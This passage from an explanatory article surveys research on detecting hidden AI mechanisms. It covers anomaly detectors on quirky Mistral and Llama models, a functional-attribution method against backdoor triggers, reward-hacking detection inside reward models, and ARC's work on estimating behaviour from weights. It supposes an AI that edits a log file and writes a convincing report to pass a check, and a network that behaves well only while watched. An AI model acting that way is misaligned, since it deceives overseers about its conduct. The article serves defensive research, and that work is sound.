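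Johnston and colleagues also scored separately the questions on which Alice and Bob agree. The best detector on Mistral, which also used unlabelled test cases, had an AUROC of 0.93 on these questions and 0.96 on the rest. On Llama the figures were 0.81 and 0.77. The detectors therefore did not need a wrong answer to detect Bob, which is encouraging for the vault, where the fake and the real diamond give the same picture. But the network may represent which character is speaking even when this has no effect on its answer, so a detector could be detecting the speaker rather than the reason for the answer.

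The best detectors available scored 0.99 on one model and 0.58 on another of similar size, trained in the same way on the same questions. Success on one outcome predictor would therefore be poor evidence of success on another, and the owner of a vault would have to plant fakes in the actual predictor's test cases. The Llama results don't refute ARC's proposal, because these detectors measured unusual activity and had no explanation of the answer. Forecasting a recording may also take a predictor much more extra computation than applying Bob's rule, which could leave a larger trace, but nobody has measured whether it does.

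### Detecting hidden triggers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* takes a different approach, which compares how cases depend on the network's weights. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a network and records how its loss on each case changes from copy to copy. If two cases rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. In its basic form, the score for a new case x is

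score(x) = the average, over trusted cases z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x).

The loss on x measures how far each altered copy's answer is from the original network's answer, so computing it doesn't require the correct answer. A low score means that no group of trusted cases explains the network's answer well.

The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For example, a small pattern can make an image classifier label any picture an airplane, so the label can result from either a real airplane or the trigger. The best version of the method for judging cases one at a time averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the attacks stopped with the accuracy lost, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

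The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But the trusted and test questions were equally hard, and addition was already among the easier tasks for other detectors. We can't tell from this result how the method would have done on Llama and the city populations.

Another test, which used a contaminated trusted set, bears on how clean such a set must be. The AUROC for one attack fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, but barely changed when 5% carried a different trigger. This fits the expectation that examples of one trick in the trusted set need not prevent the detection of another.

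These detectors were tested on classifiers and chat models, not on outcome predictors or planning policies. The difference may matter a great deal, because the method's theoretical argument relies on the fact that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact. Such a mechanism should therefore depend mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect the trusted cases. An outcome predictor would probably use much of the same knowledge of cameras and light to forecast a recording as it uses for a real diamond, so the two calculations could be harder to separate.

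The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per answer on Llama 3.1 8B with one high-end processor. At that rate, checking every plan in a best-of-1,000 search would take more than seven hours, although an owner who started with the top-rated plan would usually need to check far fewer.

### Reward models during reward hacking

Some recent experiments examine the internals of reward models. A reward model learns from human comparisons to rate answers, and its ratings are then used to train a language model. In the vault's terms, it is a judge, because it rates an answer but doesn't forecast what would happen if someone acted on it.

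Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for reward hacking in such a model. They trained the reward model to compress each answer into an internal representation that keeps what predicts human preference and discards as much else as possible. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the language model's later answers lay, in this representation, from its answers before reinforcement learning.

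Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. Ordinary answers from the same trained models stayed close to the reference, which suggests that the detector was responding to more than the effects of training. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so developers could use the rise to decide when to stop training.

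The researchers also penalised outliers during training. GPT-4 compared answers from a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty and one trained without it, using one set of prompts about harmful requests. It rated the answer from the model trained with the penalty as better in 39% of comparisons and the other model's answer as better in 16%, with the rest tied.

The hacks in this study were excessive caution, answers that missed the question, and wordy or repetitive text. GPT-4 identified them using a list of such habits, so the detector's success depends partly on those labels. The pattern did not appear reliably in standard reward models, where the outliers were more scattered, so an owner could not simply attach this detector to an existing reward model.

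The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes two related methods. One uses an auditor network that reads a reward model's second-to-last layer. The other divides the internal representation into factors that reflect human preference and factors, such as length, that do not.

These experiments cover only part of an outcome check. If an AI edits a log file and then writes a convincing report, a reward model that reads only the report may process it exactly as it would an honest one, because it does not compute how the report came about. Miao and colleagues did not test a value head, which forecasts the reward still to come. A value head would be closer to the vault's predictor, because an accurate forecast might have to account for the edited file.

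### Estimating behaviour from weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which still lacks a well-defined conjecture, and is working on a more basic problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work." Its author did not think anyone else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic.

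The current work aims to predict how a network behaves on average by analysing its weights. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for any architecture and level of precision, some "mechanistic" method does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that architecture. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the rough rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

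An example from number theory shows what this rule forbids. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, so the values sum to 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers follow the same pattern, which gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic method starts by assuming that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. It then corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

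The mechanistic estimate could still be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. ARC thinks some structure would then explain the failure, and that someone could point it out and add it to the estimate. In an AI, this structure might be a part of the network that makes the AI behave well only while people are watching. Sampling would miss it if it never became active in the samples.

ARC's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. For most random settings of the weights, a layer-by-layer method called cumulant propagation estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling.

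Earlier experiments on language models were less favourable. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) described tests on transformers with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing a particular word, such as "tree", as its top prediction for the next word. Each method had enough computing power for about 100,000 runs of the model, but the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used internal activity beat plain sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the event did better still. According to Hilton, ARC then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

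These tests included neither an outcome predictor nor an anomaly detector, and they are only indirectly relevant to the vault. ARC's current estimators work mainly on networks with random weights, and they estimate an average such as E[f] rather than identify the reasons behind one new result. A useful predictor has trained weights, and *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure that distinguishes a network from a random one. It calls continued failure on such cases "a huge red flag".

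In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining its AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". These models are tiny networks for simple tasks. ARC had described one of them, with 432 parameters, as only partly understood.

Real data is another gap. A vault's predictor has to deal with actual robbers and buildings, whose statistics nobody can derive from its weights. ARC is willing to learn these statistics from samples, reasoning that nature, unlike the model, has not been trained in a way that might lead it to fool people. ARC had spent little time on this problem, but it had gone from having no approach to seeing a series of bounded technical questions.

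### Christiano's odds

Christiano describes ARC's agenda as resting on two main bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks is less likely than not, is that these explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He considers this worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before then. Including ARC's smaller contributions, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the total risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

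The goals behind the 10% figure are to find explanations automatically, extend the methods to real-world data, and use the explanations to estimate how a model will behave. They don't include distinguishing the usual reason for a good-looking forecast from a new one, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that an outcome check will work.

Christiano calls the bet specific and falsifiable. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
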